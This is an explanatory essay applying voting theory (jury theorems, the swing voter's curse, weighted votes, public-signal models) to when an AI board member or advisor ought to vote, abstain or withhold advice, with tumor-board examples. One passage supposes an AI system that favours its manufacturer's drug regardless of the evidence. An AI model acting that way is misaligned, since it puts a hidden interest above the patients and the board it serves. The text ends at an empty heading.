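# When an AI advisor should withhold a recommendation, according to voting theory

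## The question and the model behind it

Voting theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual votes into a decision. One branch concerns groups whose members all want the same outcome and disagree only because each has different, imperfect evidence. Juries, medical boards and investment committees sometimes come close to this. Researchers who studied such groups found that a member with weak evidence can sometimes help by not voting, and that a well-informed advisor can make the decision worse by addressing everyone at once. AI systems now sit on some boards of this kind and advise others, so when they should withhold a recommendation is a practical question.

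At the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, a tumor board of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists decides how to treat patients with head and neck cancer. For *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), Buhr, Müller and colleagues ran two small language models on the files of 17 patients before the board met. The doctors discussed each case as usual, without knowing which ones the models had processed, and saw the models' recommendations only after reaching a decision. An ethics committee had required this order, and it allowed the board to correct a decision only where a model had raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged. The board changed one of its 17 recommendations, after one model pointed to a secondary finding on a CT scan that nobody had yet checked. The other model gave no clear treatment recommendation in seven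 cases and suggested more examinations. The doctors saw potential hazards for the patient in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other.

The committee worried that early advice would steer the board. A study of 17 patients cannot settle whether that worry is sound, and it helps to start with a much simpler board. Suppose three doctors must accept or reject one treatment for one patient by majority vote.

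If all three want only what is best for the patient, this is a common-interest vote, in which every member wants the correct option and they differ only in what they know. Their knowledge comes from signals, which are pieces of evidence that each point to one option, such as a biopsy result. A signal is private if only one member sees it and public if all do. The accuracy of a signal, a member or a group decision is its probability of being correct. A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, which can happen only when the other votes are tied or one apart.

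### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result about such votes in 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, state it with five assumptions. Members vote independently of one another. They all have the same accuracy, $p$. The group decides by simple majority. There are exactly two options, one of them correct. And before anyone looks at the evidence, each option is equally likely to be the correct one. For an odd number of members $N$, the accuracy of the group is then

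$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{N-h}, \qquad m = \frac{N+1}{2}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $h$ members are right, and the sum runs over every $h$ large enough to form a majority. As the group grows, $P_N$ rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below it. If $p$ is exactly one half, $P_N$ is also one half, whatever the group size.

If three doctors are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, for a total of 0.432. The board's accuracy is therefore 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, a little higher than any single member's.

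Following a single doctor's vote gives the same number. Her two colleagues are both right 36% of the time, and then her vote changes nothing. They split 48% of the time, and then her vote is pivotal and is right with probability 0.6. The total is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.648. Her vote affects the result only when the others split, and most of the theory of abstention is based on this observation.

Larger boards move further in whichever direction $p$ points:

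| Members | Each at 0.4 | Each at 0.5 | Each at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.500 | 0.683 |
| 25 | 0.154 | 0.500 | 0.846 |

*Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) gives the bottom right figure for a jury of 25. The probability that the majority is correct rises much faster with group size when members are more accurate. Grofman and colleagues note that when each member is right with probability 0.8, it exceeds 0.99 with 13 voters.

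To see why one half is the dividing line, add two members to a board of $N$. They can change the result only if the board stood one vote apart. Either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers are right, or it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the gain in accuracy,

$$P_{N+2} - P_N = \binom{N}{m}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{m}\,(2p-1),$$

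and its sign depends only on whether $p$ exceeds one half. Going from one doctor to three at 0.6 gains 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048. At 0.4 the same step loses 0.048, and a board like that does best with a single voter. (It would do better still by choosing the opposite of whatever the majority wanted, if only it knew.)

The assumption that real boards most plainly violate is independence. Doctors who read the same misleading scan tend to go wrong together. Mistakes that fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce are called correlated errors, and a larger majority does not cancel them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a weaker version of the theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, that allows for correlated errors. In this version, accuracy still rises with group size, but it levels off at the probability that the shared evidence points the right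 way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the scans mislead in one patient out of ten and point the right way in the rest, a board of a thousand doctors cannot be more than 90% accurate.

The theorem also assumes that members vote for the option their own evidence favors, but people who share a goal might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. That split would mean four competent colleagues believe in innocence, so innocence is likelier than she thought, and she votes to acquit. Her argument assumes that the others vote sincerely, so it fails if everyone adopts it. It also requires some asymmetry, because under Condorcet's own assumptions the eight votes cancel exactly and her own evidence still favors guilt.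 The swing voter's curse can arise when members differ in accuracy. A poorly informed member who considers the case where her vote is decisive can then have a good reason not to vote, because her vote may overturn the choice of better-informed members.

### An AI that votes and an AI that advises

The model can include an AI system as a member whose vote counts like any other. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, did this on paper in October 2025. Its *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model, as an independent board member with voting rights. At its first board meeting, SKAI reported figures on the fund's purchases from domestic producers. The official account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), mentions no vote.

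The alternative is an advisor, which has no vote but gives its recommendation to all the voters. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, chose this arrangement in February 2024 for an AI system called Aiden Insight. It attends board meetings as a non-voting observer, and Fortune (2024) lists risk assessment and compliance monitoring among its tasks. The Abu Dhabi Media Office adds that it will offer its analysis while the directors are still talking. The two roles can overlap. SKAI's developers also intend it to produce recommendations on each agenda item, and a director that presents its analysis to the whole board and then votes is both voter and advisor.

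Karge, Ferguson and colleagues model the advisor's position formally in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*. Each person on a panel first forms a view. The AI's preferred option then appears, and each person copies it with probability π and otherwise keeps the original view. Only the human votes count. A single voter's accuracy is then π times the AI's accuracy plus (1 − π) times the voter's unassisted accuracy. Karge and colleagues call this order of events AI-follow. In the alternative, AI-first, the recommendation is there from the start and can shape the first impression. They study AI-follow partly because it leaves an unassisted judgment to compare against. The Mainz procedure was a version of AI-follow, except that the doctors agreed on a decision as a group before they saw anything from the AI.

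At π = 1, everyone follows the public signal regardless of their private signal. This is called obedient voting, and it makes it easy to compare an AI that votes with one that advises. Suppose four doctors and an AI each have an accuracy of 0.6, all are independent, and a coin toss settles any tie. If the AI votes, the board has five votes and an accuracy of 0.683. If the AI is silent, the four doctors reach 0.648, the same as three would. If the AI advises and all four obey, the board is only as accurate as the AI, at 0.6. Silence therefore lowers the board's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points if the AI is a voter, but raises it by almost 5 if the AI is an advisor. Complete obedience is an extreme case, and a more accurate AI would change these figures, but the example shows that whether the AI should keep quiet depends on which position it holds.

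### Abstaining, withholding, deferring, delegating

The kind of silence also matters. Abstaining means having a vote and not casting it, which raises the weight of everyone who votes. Delegating means giving one's vote to a chosen member, whose weight rises by one. For an advisor, withholding a recommendation means having a view on the question and sharing it with nobody. Deferring means passing a particular case to a named person or group, who must then decide it. A designer can automate any of these with a confidence threshold, the level of estimated reliability below which the system stays silent.

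An example from Grofman and colleagues shows how voting, abstaining and delegating can lead to different accuracies. A board has three members with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Suppose the weakest member is an AI and the other two are doctors. The doctors are both right with probability 0.42 and disagree with probability 0.46, so if the AI votes, the board's accuracy is 0.42 + 0.46 × 0.55 = 0.673. If the AI abstains and a coin toss settles ties, accuracy drops to 0.42 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the AI delegates its vote to the better doctor, that doctor controls two of the three votes, so the board's accuracy is 0.70.

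On this board, then, the AI should vote if its only alternative is to abstain, but should delegate if it can. Voting beats abstaining whenever the AI's accuracy is above 0.5, but beats delegating only above about 0.61, where 0.42 + 0.46 times that accuracy reaches 0.70. Grofman and colleagues reach the same verdict with a general rule that weights each independent vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The weights here are roughly 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the best member outweighs the other two together. If the weakest member's accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.65, simple majority would again be the best rule. If the better doctor broke ties instead of a coin, abstaining would also give 0.70.

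Deferring the case to the better doctor also produces 0.70, but only because the board is small. On a board of nine, delegating a vote gives the recipient one extra vote among nine, while deferring the case gives them the whole decision. Deferring also places a duty on the recipient, unlike abstaining or withholding.

A study at a hospital in Van, Turkey, is a clear example of withholding. In *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for a treatment plan for each of 100 cancer patients and never showed the answers to the tumor board, which decided by consensus. They withheld the answers so that they could compare the two sets of decisions, regardless of how reliable the model was on a given case. The Mainz ethics committee asked only for a delay. The seven cases in which one of the Mainz models gave no clear recommendation fit none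 of the four definitions well, because the model left the treatment question open without passing it to anyone in particular, and its suggestion of further tests was itself advice.

### Questions with a correct answer

All of these calculations need a correct answer that does not depend on how the group votes. There is one when logicians judge whether an argument is valid, and when climate experts predict the average temperature in 2100, even though nobody can check it yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a parliament's decision on health spending as a harder case, because the correct decision would depend on facts about what is valuable, and some philosophers doubt that such facts exist. It also suggests that the problem in politics is often an ambiguous question. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would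 best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

Tumor boards fall somewhere in between. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) found that language models agreed with a board's decisions in roughly 60% to 70% of cases, but it cautions that those decisions need not be the single correct answer, since expert boards can reasonably differ. The same caution applies to the study in Van, in which Dogan and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.764. Kappa measures how closely ChatGPT matched the board, corrected for chance agreement. To apply the jury theorem, we would need to know how often each of them was right, which kappa does not measure.

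A single medical decision often contains both sorts of question. Whether a tumor will shrink under chemotherapy has an answer, even if the available scans don't reveal it. Whether four more months of life are worth the side effects depends on what the patient wants. Accuracy is undefined for that second question, so an AI can't improve it by staying silent. The AI may still have good reason to withhold a recommendation there, above all because the choice belongs to the patient, and that reason would apply equally to a system that never made a medical mistake. The common-interest vote also excludes partisans, who support one option whatever the facts, though some models mix them with voters who care about being correct.

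## Theory: when a member of the group should abstain

On the board with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weakest member did better to vote than to abstain. On many other boards, the weakest member does better to abstain, sometimes by a wide margin. Feddersen and Pesendorfer explained why in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1995), which addresses a puzzle about American elections. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but nearly a million fewer voted on a constitutional amendment that came first on the same ballot. The people who skipped the amendment were already in the booth, so the usual explanation for abstention, that voting takes time and trouble, does not fit. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proposed that a voter who knows little about a question can have good reason to leave it to others, even when voting takes no effort.

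### The swing voter's curse, step by step

Consider a board of seven doctors choosing between two treatments that are equally likely to be right. One doctor has no evidence at all. Each of her six colleagues has a one-in-four chance of knowing the answer for certain, independently of the rest, and any colleague who doesn't know abstains. A coin toss settles ties. She can work out the effect of her vote from the number of colleagues who know:

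- Nobody knows (probability 0.178). If she abstains, the coin decides and is right half the time. Her guess would be right equally often, so her vote makes no difference to accuracy.
- Exactly one colleague knows (probability 0.356). If she abstains, that colleague's vote settles the matter correctly. If she votes and happens to guess right, nothing changes. If she guesses wrong, she creates a tie, and the coin then picks the wrong treatment half the time. Voting therefore costs ½ × ½ = ¼ of this probability.
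- Two or more colleagues know (probability 0.466). They outvote her whatever she does.

Her vote lowers the board's accuracy by 0.356 / 4 = 0.089, from 0.911 to 0.822, because the only informed votes it can cancel are correct ones.

A doctor with some evidence for one treatment may still have reason to abstain. Suppose everyone who doesn't know the answer considers treatment A right with probability π. When nobody knows, voting for A raises the chance of a correct decision by π − ½ compared with the coin toss. When one colleague knows, it lowers that chance by (1 − π)/2, since the vote does damage only if A is wrong. With the probabilities above, the gain exceeds the loss only if π is greater than 0.75, so a doctor on this board who is 70% sure of her answer should still abstain.

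In an example from Feddersen and Pesendorfer, voters choose between the status quo and a reform that is worth having only if its cost is low. Uninformed voters are 90% sure that the cost is high, yet they should still abstain. At least one voter knows the true cost, but nobody knows how many do. Suppose all the uninformed voters back the status quo. One of their votes can be pivotal only if somebody has voted for the reform, and only an informed voter who knows that the cost is low would do that. An uninformed vote is therefore wrong whenever it matters, so each uninformed voter would rather switch to the reform. But if they all switched, each would want to switch back for the same reason. Abstaining ends this cycle, because if the other uninformed voters abstain, one more vote can change the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and then only for the worse.

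The name comes from the winner's curse in auction theory. A bidder who wins an oil lease learns that everyone else thought it was worth less, and has probably paid too much. In both auctions and voting, people should base their decision on what would have to be true for their action to matter.

The general result is that a voter who is exactly indifferent between the two candidates, taking into account how everyone else votes, strictly prefers to abstain as long as some voters may be informed. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*, describe an error that Bahar Leventoglu discovered in the original proof and supply a correct one. The original proof assumed in effect that the correct candidate is always more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind, which can be false if the wrong candidate has many partisans.

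### Voting to cancel a partisan

Partisans give uninformed members a reason to vote. Suppose a board has three members: a surgeon who always votes to operate, an oncologist who knows the right treatment, and a third member who knows nothing. Operating is right in half of all cases. If the third member abstains, the board is correct whenever operating is right, but the surgeon and the oncologist tie whenever it is wrong, so the board's accuracy is 0.75. If the third member always votes against operating, that vote cancels the surgeon's and the oncologist decides every case, which raises the accuracy to 1. Always voting to operate would reduce it to 0.5.

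With several uninformed members, each has to allow for what the others do, because too many opposing votes would create a bias the other way. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, calculated how uninformed members should vote when seven members want the correct option and each has a one-in-four chance of knowing it. Without partisans, the uninformed should always abstain. With two partisans on one side, each uninformed member should vote against them with probability 0.36 and otherwise abstain. With four, the probability rises to 0.76. Since 5.25 of the seven are uninformed on average, these rates produce about 1.9 and 4.0 opposing votes, nearly one for each partisan. If the partisans' option has a 5/9 prior probability of being correct, the rates fall only slightly, to 0.33 and 0.73, so uninformed members should sometimes vote for the option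 they consider less likely to be correct.

In a large electorate, the uninformed only need to make up the difference between the two partisan camps. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of voters who are partisans of candidates 0 and 1, with $p_0$ the larger. Let $p_i$ be the share of independents, who want the correct candidate, and $q$ the fraction of them who are informed. According to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, the fraction of uninformed independents who vote for candidate 1 approaches

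$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_i\,(1-q)},$$

and the rest abstain. (If there are too few of them to close the gap, they all vote for candidate 1.) In their illustration, partisans make up 36% and 28% of the electorate and independents the other 36%, of whom a tenth are informed. The uninformed independents are then 32.4% of the electorate. About 8% of the electorate votes to offset the larger camp and about 24% abstains, which leaves the decision to the informed 3.6%. As the electorate grows, the winner is almost certain to be the candidate that fully informed voters would have elected.

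An AI member could also vote to cancel out partisans, but its votes would then reveal little about its view of the case. Colleagues who took a vote against operating as a medical judgment would be misled. The policy suits a member whose vote nobody treats as advice, and most people on a hospital board would treat an AI's vote as advice.

### When everyone knows something

In the models so far, members either know the answer or know nothing. Doctors and AI systems usually fall in between. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, McMurray (2013) gives every citizen a private signal with an accuracy between 0.5 and 1. Citizens know their own accuracy and how accuracy is distributed across the population. All want the correct option, voting is free, and nobody knows exactly how many other citizens there are.

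Take a citizen with accuracy $q$. Let $P$ be the probability that one more vote for the correct option would change the result, and $\tilde P$ the probability that one more vote for the wrong option would. Voting gains $qP$ and costs $(1-q)\tilde P$, so she should vote if

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{\tilde P}{P}.$$

If the other voters are right more often than wrong, the correct option is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind. This makes $\tilde P$ larger than $P$ and puts the cutoff above 0.5, so some citizens should abstain even though their evidence favors one option.

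One might expect the cutoff to climb towards 1 in a large electorate, where even a citizen with an accuracy of 0.99 has many better-informed peers. It doesn't, because in a large election a one-vote lead is only slightly better evidence than a tie about which side is right. McMurray shows that the ratio $\tilde P/P$ settles at a fixed value. If $v$ is the average accuracy of those who vote, the limiting cutoff $T$ satisfies

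$$\frac{T}{1-T} = \sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

Suppose accuracy is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The average voter's accuracy is then $(1+T)/2$, and the equation gives a cutoff of about 0.71. About 59% of citizens vote, with an average accuracy of about 85%. The average citizen's accuracy is 0.75, so the roughly one in twelve citizens between 0.71 and 0.75 should vote even though they are below average. Their votes are less accurate than the average vote, but there are enough of them to make a collective mistake less likely. McMurray finds that forcing the other 41% to vote, or persuading the below-average voters to stay at home, would make the election less accurate.

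The cutoff also depends on other people's accuracy. If those who already vote become better informed, the cutoff rises, and some citizens should stop voting even though their own accuracy has not changed. Whether an AI member should vote can therefore change when another member's system is updated.

The economist Robin Hanson explains this more simply in *Why Abstaining Helps*, on Overcoming Bias. Suppose a vote for one option counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. A weakly informed voter moves the expected total slightly in the right direction but also adds random variation. If the variation grows proportionally more than the expected total, the better option becomes less likely to win. How many people should abstain depends heavily on how unequally informed they are. Hanson considers ten thousand voters whose evidence weakens in proportion to their rank, so that the tenth-best has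 a tenth of the best voter's correlation with the truth. In this case, 80% should abstain even if everyone else votes, and if everyone abstains optimally, only two people should vote. If the voters were much more equally informed, all ten thousand should vote.

### Votes with the right weights

All of these results assume that votes count equally. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out how they should count if the group knows each member's accuracy. Start with two equally likely options and independent members. A vote for option A from a member with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds in favor of A by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote against A divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into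 addition, so the group should add up the weights

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

on each side and choose the side with the larger total. No other way of combining the votes is more accurate.

Shapley and Grofman apply the rule to a group of five with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Simple majority gives an accuracy of 0.877, which is worse than the 0.900 the group would get by following one of its two best members. The weighted vote gives 0.927. Under it, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. The weak members' votes therefore improve the group's accuracy under the weighted rule, but reduce it under simple majority.

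A member's weight depends only on that member's own accuracy and is positive for anyone better than chance. With independent errors and correct weights, no such member needs to abstain, because their vote changes the result only when it should. Abstention helps in ordinary elections because the ballot allows only two weights, one and zero, so a member who deserves a small weight must take one or the other. As McMurray points out, abstaining lets poorly informed citizens transfer weight to better-informed ones.

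### Two boards of three

Two three-member boards show how much a member's decision to abstain should depend on the accuracy of the others. On the first board, one member has an accuracy of 0.9 and the other two have 0.6 each. On the second, the accuracies are 0.7, 0.65 and 0.65. On both boards, errors are independent and a coin toss settles ties.

If all three vote on the unequal board, the strong member is right 90% of the time, and the majority is then right if at least one other member is also right, which has probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. When the strong member is wrong, the other two must both be right, which has probability 0.6² = 0.36. The board's accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792, against 0.90 for the strong member alone, so the weaker pair would do better to abstain. On the other board, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 0.8775 + 0.3 × 0.4225 = 0.741, against 0.70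 if the pair abstains, so everyone should vote.

| Accuracies | All vote | One weaker member abstains | Both weaker members abstain | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.792 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.7, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.700 | 0.741 |

The weighted vote matches the better outcome on both boards without anyone abstaining. With weights in natural logarithms, the strong member of the unequal board can outvote the other two by 2.20 to 0.81. On the other board, any two members can outvote the third, because even the strongest member has a weight of 0.85 against a combined 1.24 for the other two.

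Suppose a group has one strong member with accuracy $s$ and two weaker members with accuracy $w$. The weaker members should vote if the square of $w/(1-w)$ exceeds $s/(1-s)$. They need an accuracy above 0.75 if the strong member's is 0.9, and above about 0.60 if it is 0.7. The equation for McMurray's cutoff has the same form, with the average voter in place of the strong member.

No fixed confidence threshold can handle both situations. Suppose the two weaker members are AI systems that abstain when their estimated reliability is below 0.68. On the board with accuracies of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.65, they abstain, and the board's accuracy is 0.70 when it could have been 0.741. If they join a doctor with an accuracy of 0.9 on a case where each of them reaches 0.7, they vote, and the group's accuracy is 0.868 when it could have been 0.9. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that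 makes the systems abstain at 0.7 also makes them abstain at 0.65. Hard cases lower everyone's accuracy together, so a system that abstains whenever its own confidence drops may do so exactly when the doctors need another opinion.

Group size also matters. Two members at 0.6 voting with a colleague at 0.9 make the board less accurate than that colleague alone, but forty of them raise its accuracy to about 0.92. Grofman and colleagues list a general theorem that adding members who are worse than the existing average can make a group more accurate, provided the newcomers are better than chance on average. The tie-breaking rule can also change whether a member should abstain: if the strong member decided ties instead of a coin toss, one abstention on the unequal board would be as good as two.

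### Does an AI member fit the assumptions?

The middle column of the table shows how a member who changes their behavior alone can make the result worse. On the unequal board, the best outcome requires both weaker members to abstain. If only one does, accuracy falls from 0.792 to 0.750, so a member who expects the other to vote should vote too. Everyone voting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no member can improve the result by changing only their own behavior. On the other board, joint abstention is also an equilibrium, because accuracy would fall from 0.70 to 0.675 if only one of the abstaining members voted. That board can get stuck with too much abstention even though all three members want the same thing and understand the situation perfectly.

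McMurray's argument that voluntary turnout can be optimal uses an observation he credits to McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*. When members' interests coincide, the best pattern of voting and abstaining for the group is always an equilibrium, because if any member could improve on it, it would not be the best. But an equilibrium need not be the best pattern, as the two boards show. In large electorates with smoothly spread accuracies, McMurray finds a single limiting cutoff, so inferior equilibria are mainly a problem for small groups. Morton and Tyran (2011), in *Let the experts decide?*, found the problem among real people in laboratory committees, where many poorly informed members abstained even when it would have been best for everyone to vote.

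Designers can program two AI members jointly, or announce an AI's rule in advance so that the doctors can adapt to it. But if every system on a panel waits for someone more reliable, there may be no votes, which leaves the decision to a coin toss. In that case, any member who is better than chance should vote. The effort of voting creates further equilibria. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, study people who vote only if their chance of being pivotal seems worth the effort. They find stable near-ties in which the option most people prefer may win no more often than the other. Voting may take an AI almost no effort, but the doctors on the same panel still have to read the file.

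Knowing who is accurate is probably the harder requirement. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call the assumption that members' accuracy is fully known very restrictive and often far from true. An AI would need to know both its own accuracy and its colleagues' accuracy on the case at hand, and its average over past cases may not reveal its accuracy on this one. McMurray suggests a rule of thumb that requires only a ranking of citizens by how well informed they are. A citizen who expects three quarters of the electorate to vote should vote unless she belongs to the least-informed quarter. The model can accommodate uncertainty about one's own accuracy with little change, but overconfidence leads too many people to vote. If the pair on the unequal board wrongly believe that their accuracy is 0.8, they will vote and lower the board's accuracy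 by almost 11 percentage points.

Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate accuracy when the correct answers are unknown. The more often a member agrees with the majority, the more accurate that member probably is. Suppose an AI has accuracy $p$ and a board has accuracy $g$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate exceeds one half by $2(p-\tfrac12)(g-\tfrac12)$. If the board is right more than half the time, agreement with it increases with the AI's accuracy, and a hospital could use it to rank several AI systems well before patient outcomes are known. But if a system has learned to make the same mistakes as the doctors, it will agree with them on cases they get wrong, and the estimate will be too high.

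The voting calculations also fail when errors are correlated. Suppose the two weaker members of the 0.7, 0.65, 0.65 board are copies of one AI that always agree. They always form a majority, so the board's accuracy is 0.65, and both copies should abstain. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating such a cluster as a single member with a single weight. With more unusual patterns of error, the best rule may not be a weighted vote at all. Shapley and Grofman describe a board of three on which one unidentified member is certain to be wrong, while each of the others is independently right with probability 0.9. A unanimous vote on that board is always wrong. Simple majority is right 81% of the time, and the group can raise this to 82% by reversing every unanimous decision.

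The models also depend on voters sharing a goal, at least in part. McMurray allows a minority to want the opposite of what most citizens want, and finds that some people still abstain, though fewer. Kim and Fey (2005) study sharper conflict, in electorates where two groups want opposite outcomes whatever the facts turn out to be. In some equilibria, the candidate preferred by a minority almost surely wins in one of the two possible situations, leaving up to two thirds of voters dissatisfied.

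For an AI member, a shared goal means that the objective it learned in training matches the board's. A system that favors its manufacturer's drug regardless of the evidence is a partisan in this theory, and uninformed colleagues have reason to vote against it. Even a system with the right objective needs information about whether its colleagues share that objective. On the board with the surgeon who always operates, an uninformed AI that abstained would leave the board with a 0.75 chance of deciding correctly, whereas a vote against operating would cancel the surgeon's vote and let the oncologist decide every case.

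## Theory: when a recommendation heard by everyone does harm

An advisor without a vote affects the outcome only through the people who follow it. Its opinion counts as one vote if one board member follows it, and decides the outcome if everyone does. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) models this by adding a public signal to Condorcet's setting. Each of the $n$ members (an odd number) has a private signal with accuracy $p$, and all of them see a public signal with a higher accuracy, $q$. The signals err independently, nobody may abstain, and the members do not talk before they vote. The public signal in the paper represents an expert's opinion, but it could equally represent an AI's recommendation to a board of doctors.

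### Ignoring, obeying and weighing the advice

Suppose seven doctors are each right 65% of the time and an AI is right 70% of the time. The choice is difficult only when a doctor's own evidence conflicts with the AI's recommendation, which happens 44% of the time.

Suppose first that all the doctors ignore the AI and vote on their own signals. One doctor's vote decides the outcome only if the other six split three to three, and then their signals cancel. That leaves her own signal and the AI's, and she should follow the AI's because it is better. Every other doctor can reason the same way, so ignoring a better public signal is not an equilibrium.

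Obedient voting is an equilibrium. If six doctors follow the AI, the seventh cannot change the result and has no reason to vote differently. Obedient voting remains an equilibrium even if the others sometimes vote for the wrong option by accident, provided they do so equally often whether or not their signals agree. A tie among them then gives no information about the right treatment, so the seventh doctor is again comparing 0.65 with 0.7.

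There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which doctors who agree with the AI vote accordingly and those who disagree follow their own evidence with probability

$$\beta = \frac{1-A}{p-A(1-p)}, \qquad A=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\frac{2}{n-1}}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\frac{n+1}{n-1}}.$$

For this board $\beta$ is about 0.94, and with fifteen doctors it is about 0.97. A tie is now informative because some votes for the AI's option come from doctors whose own evidence pointed the other way. A three-to-three split therefore means that the private evidence leans against the AI. At the right value of $\beta$, this lean offsets the AI's advantage over a single doctor, so a doctor whose evidence conflicts with the AI's recommendation is indifferent between the two options.

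Kawamura and Vlaseros prove that no other strategy shared by all the members makes the board more accurate than the mixed equilibrium. Ignoring the AI is one such strategy, and it gives the same accuracy as never hearing the AI. The mixed equilibrium is therefore more accurate than either never hearing the AI or always obeying it. With seven members, its accuracy is 0.8027, compared with 0.8002 without the AI and 0.70 with obedience. With fifteen, the figures are 0.8878, 0.8868 and 0.70. Weighing the advice properly improves accuracy very little here, because an AI with an accuracy of 0.7 is barely better than one doctor, but obeying it reduces accuracy a great deal.

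If the public signal is accurate enough, the mixed equilibrium disappears and obedience becomes the best shared strategy. To find where, suppose that almost everyone obeys and one doctor considers dissenting. Her dissent matters only if half of the other members have already dissented, and each of them did so because of a private signal against the AI. The votes for the AI's option reveal almost nothing, since nearly everyone casts them regardless. With her own signal, that makes $(n+1)/2$ private signals against the AI. Each of them multiplies the odds against the AI's option by $r = p/(1-p)$, so dissent is worthwhile only if $q$ is below

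$$\bar q = \frac{r^{(n+1)/2}}{1+r^{(n+1)/2}}.$$

For $p$ = 0.65 this bound is about 0.92 with seven voters and 0.993 with fifteen.

### The silence test

If the voters will obey, a recommendation makes the group exactly as accurate as the advisor. If the advisor withholds it, the group has the jury accuracy of its private signals. Withholding therefore pays when $q$ lies between $p$ and that jury accuracy. (Below $p$, voters can ignore the advice in equilibrium, and speaking does no harm.)

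| Voters at 0.65 | Accuracy if the advisor is silent | Obedience is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.718 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 7 | 0.800 | 0.922 |
| 15 | 0.887 | 0.993 |

An AI with an accuracy of 0.85 should therefore give its recommendation to a group of seven doctors who will all follow it, but not to a group of fifteen, even though it is far more accurate than any one of them. A fixed confidence threshold fails for an advisor, just as it does for a voting member.

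The middle column assumes that the doctors' errors are independent. If their errors are correlated, these figures are too high, and a less accurate AI may be worth hearing, provided it does not make the same mistakes. A hospital applying the test should therefore use its board's measured accuracy without advice, if that figure is available, rather than the jury formula.

Silence is only second best, because voters who weighed the advice properly would gain from it, sometimes considerably. With seven voters and an advisor who is right 80% of the time, the group is also right 80% of the time, whether the advisor stays silent or every voter follows the recommendation. Someone who could see all eight signals and weight them correctly would be right 86% of the time. In that case the silence test compares two equally poor options.

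Real voters may follow the AI's advice only some of the time. In the copying model described earlier, which goes back to Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter adopts the AI's choice with probability $\pi$, and a little copying helps. For seven voters who are each right with probability 0.65 and an AI that is right with probability 0.7, the best value of $\pi$ is about 0.06, which reproduces the mixed equilibrium. Once $\pi$ exceeds about 0.13, the group would do better if the AI made no recommendation.

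A large group can be more accurate than its AI advisor only if the majority can still be right when the AI is wrong. In that case, a voter is correct only if they don't copy the AI and have good evidence, which has probability $(1-\pi)p$. This probability must exceed one half, so at $p$ = 0.65 copying must stay below 23%. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a general version of this limit and translates it into correlations. If the advisor and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two voters' choices is $\pi^2$, which is only about 0.05 at the 23% limit. A hospital could easily overlook a correlation that small in its voting records, yet above it even a very large group is no more accurate than its advisor. Laboratory groups went well past this limit. Kawamura and Vlaseros found that their committees' decisions almost always matched the public signal.

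### Advisors with unequal audiences

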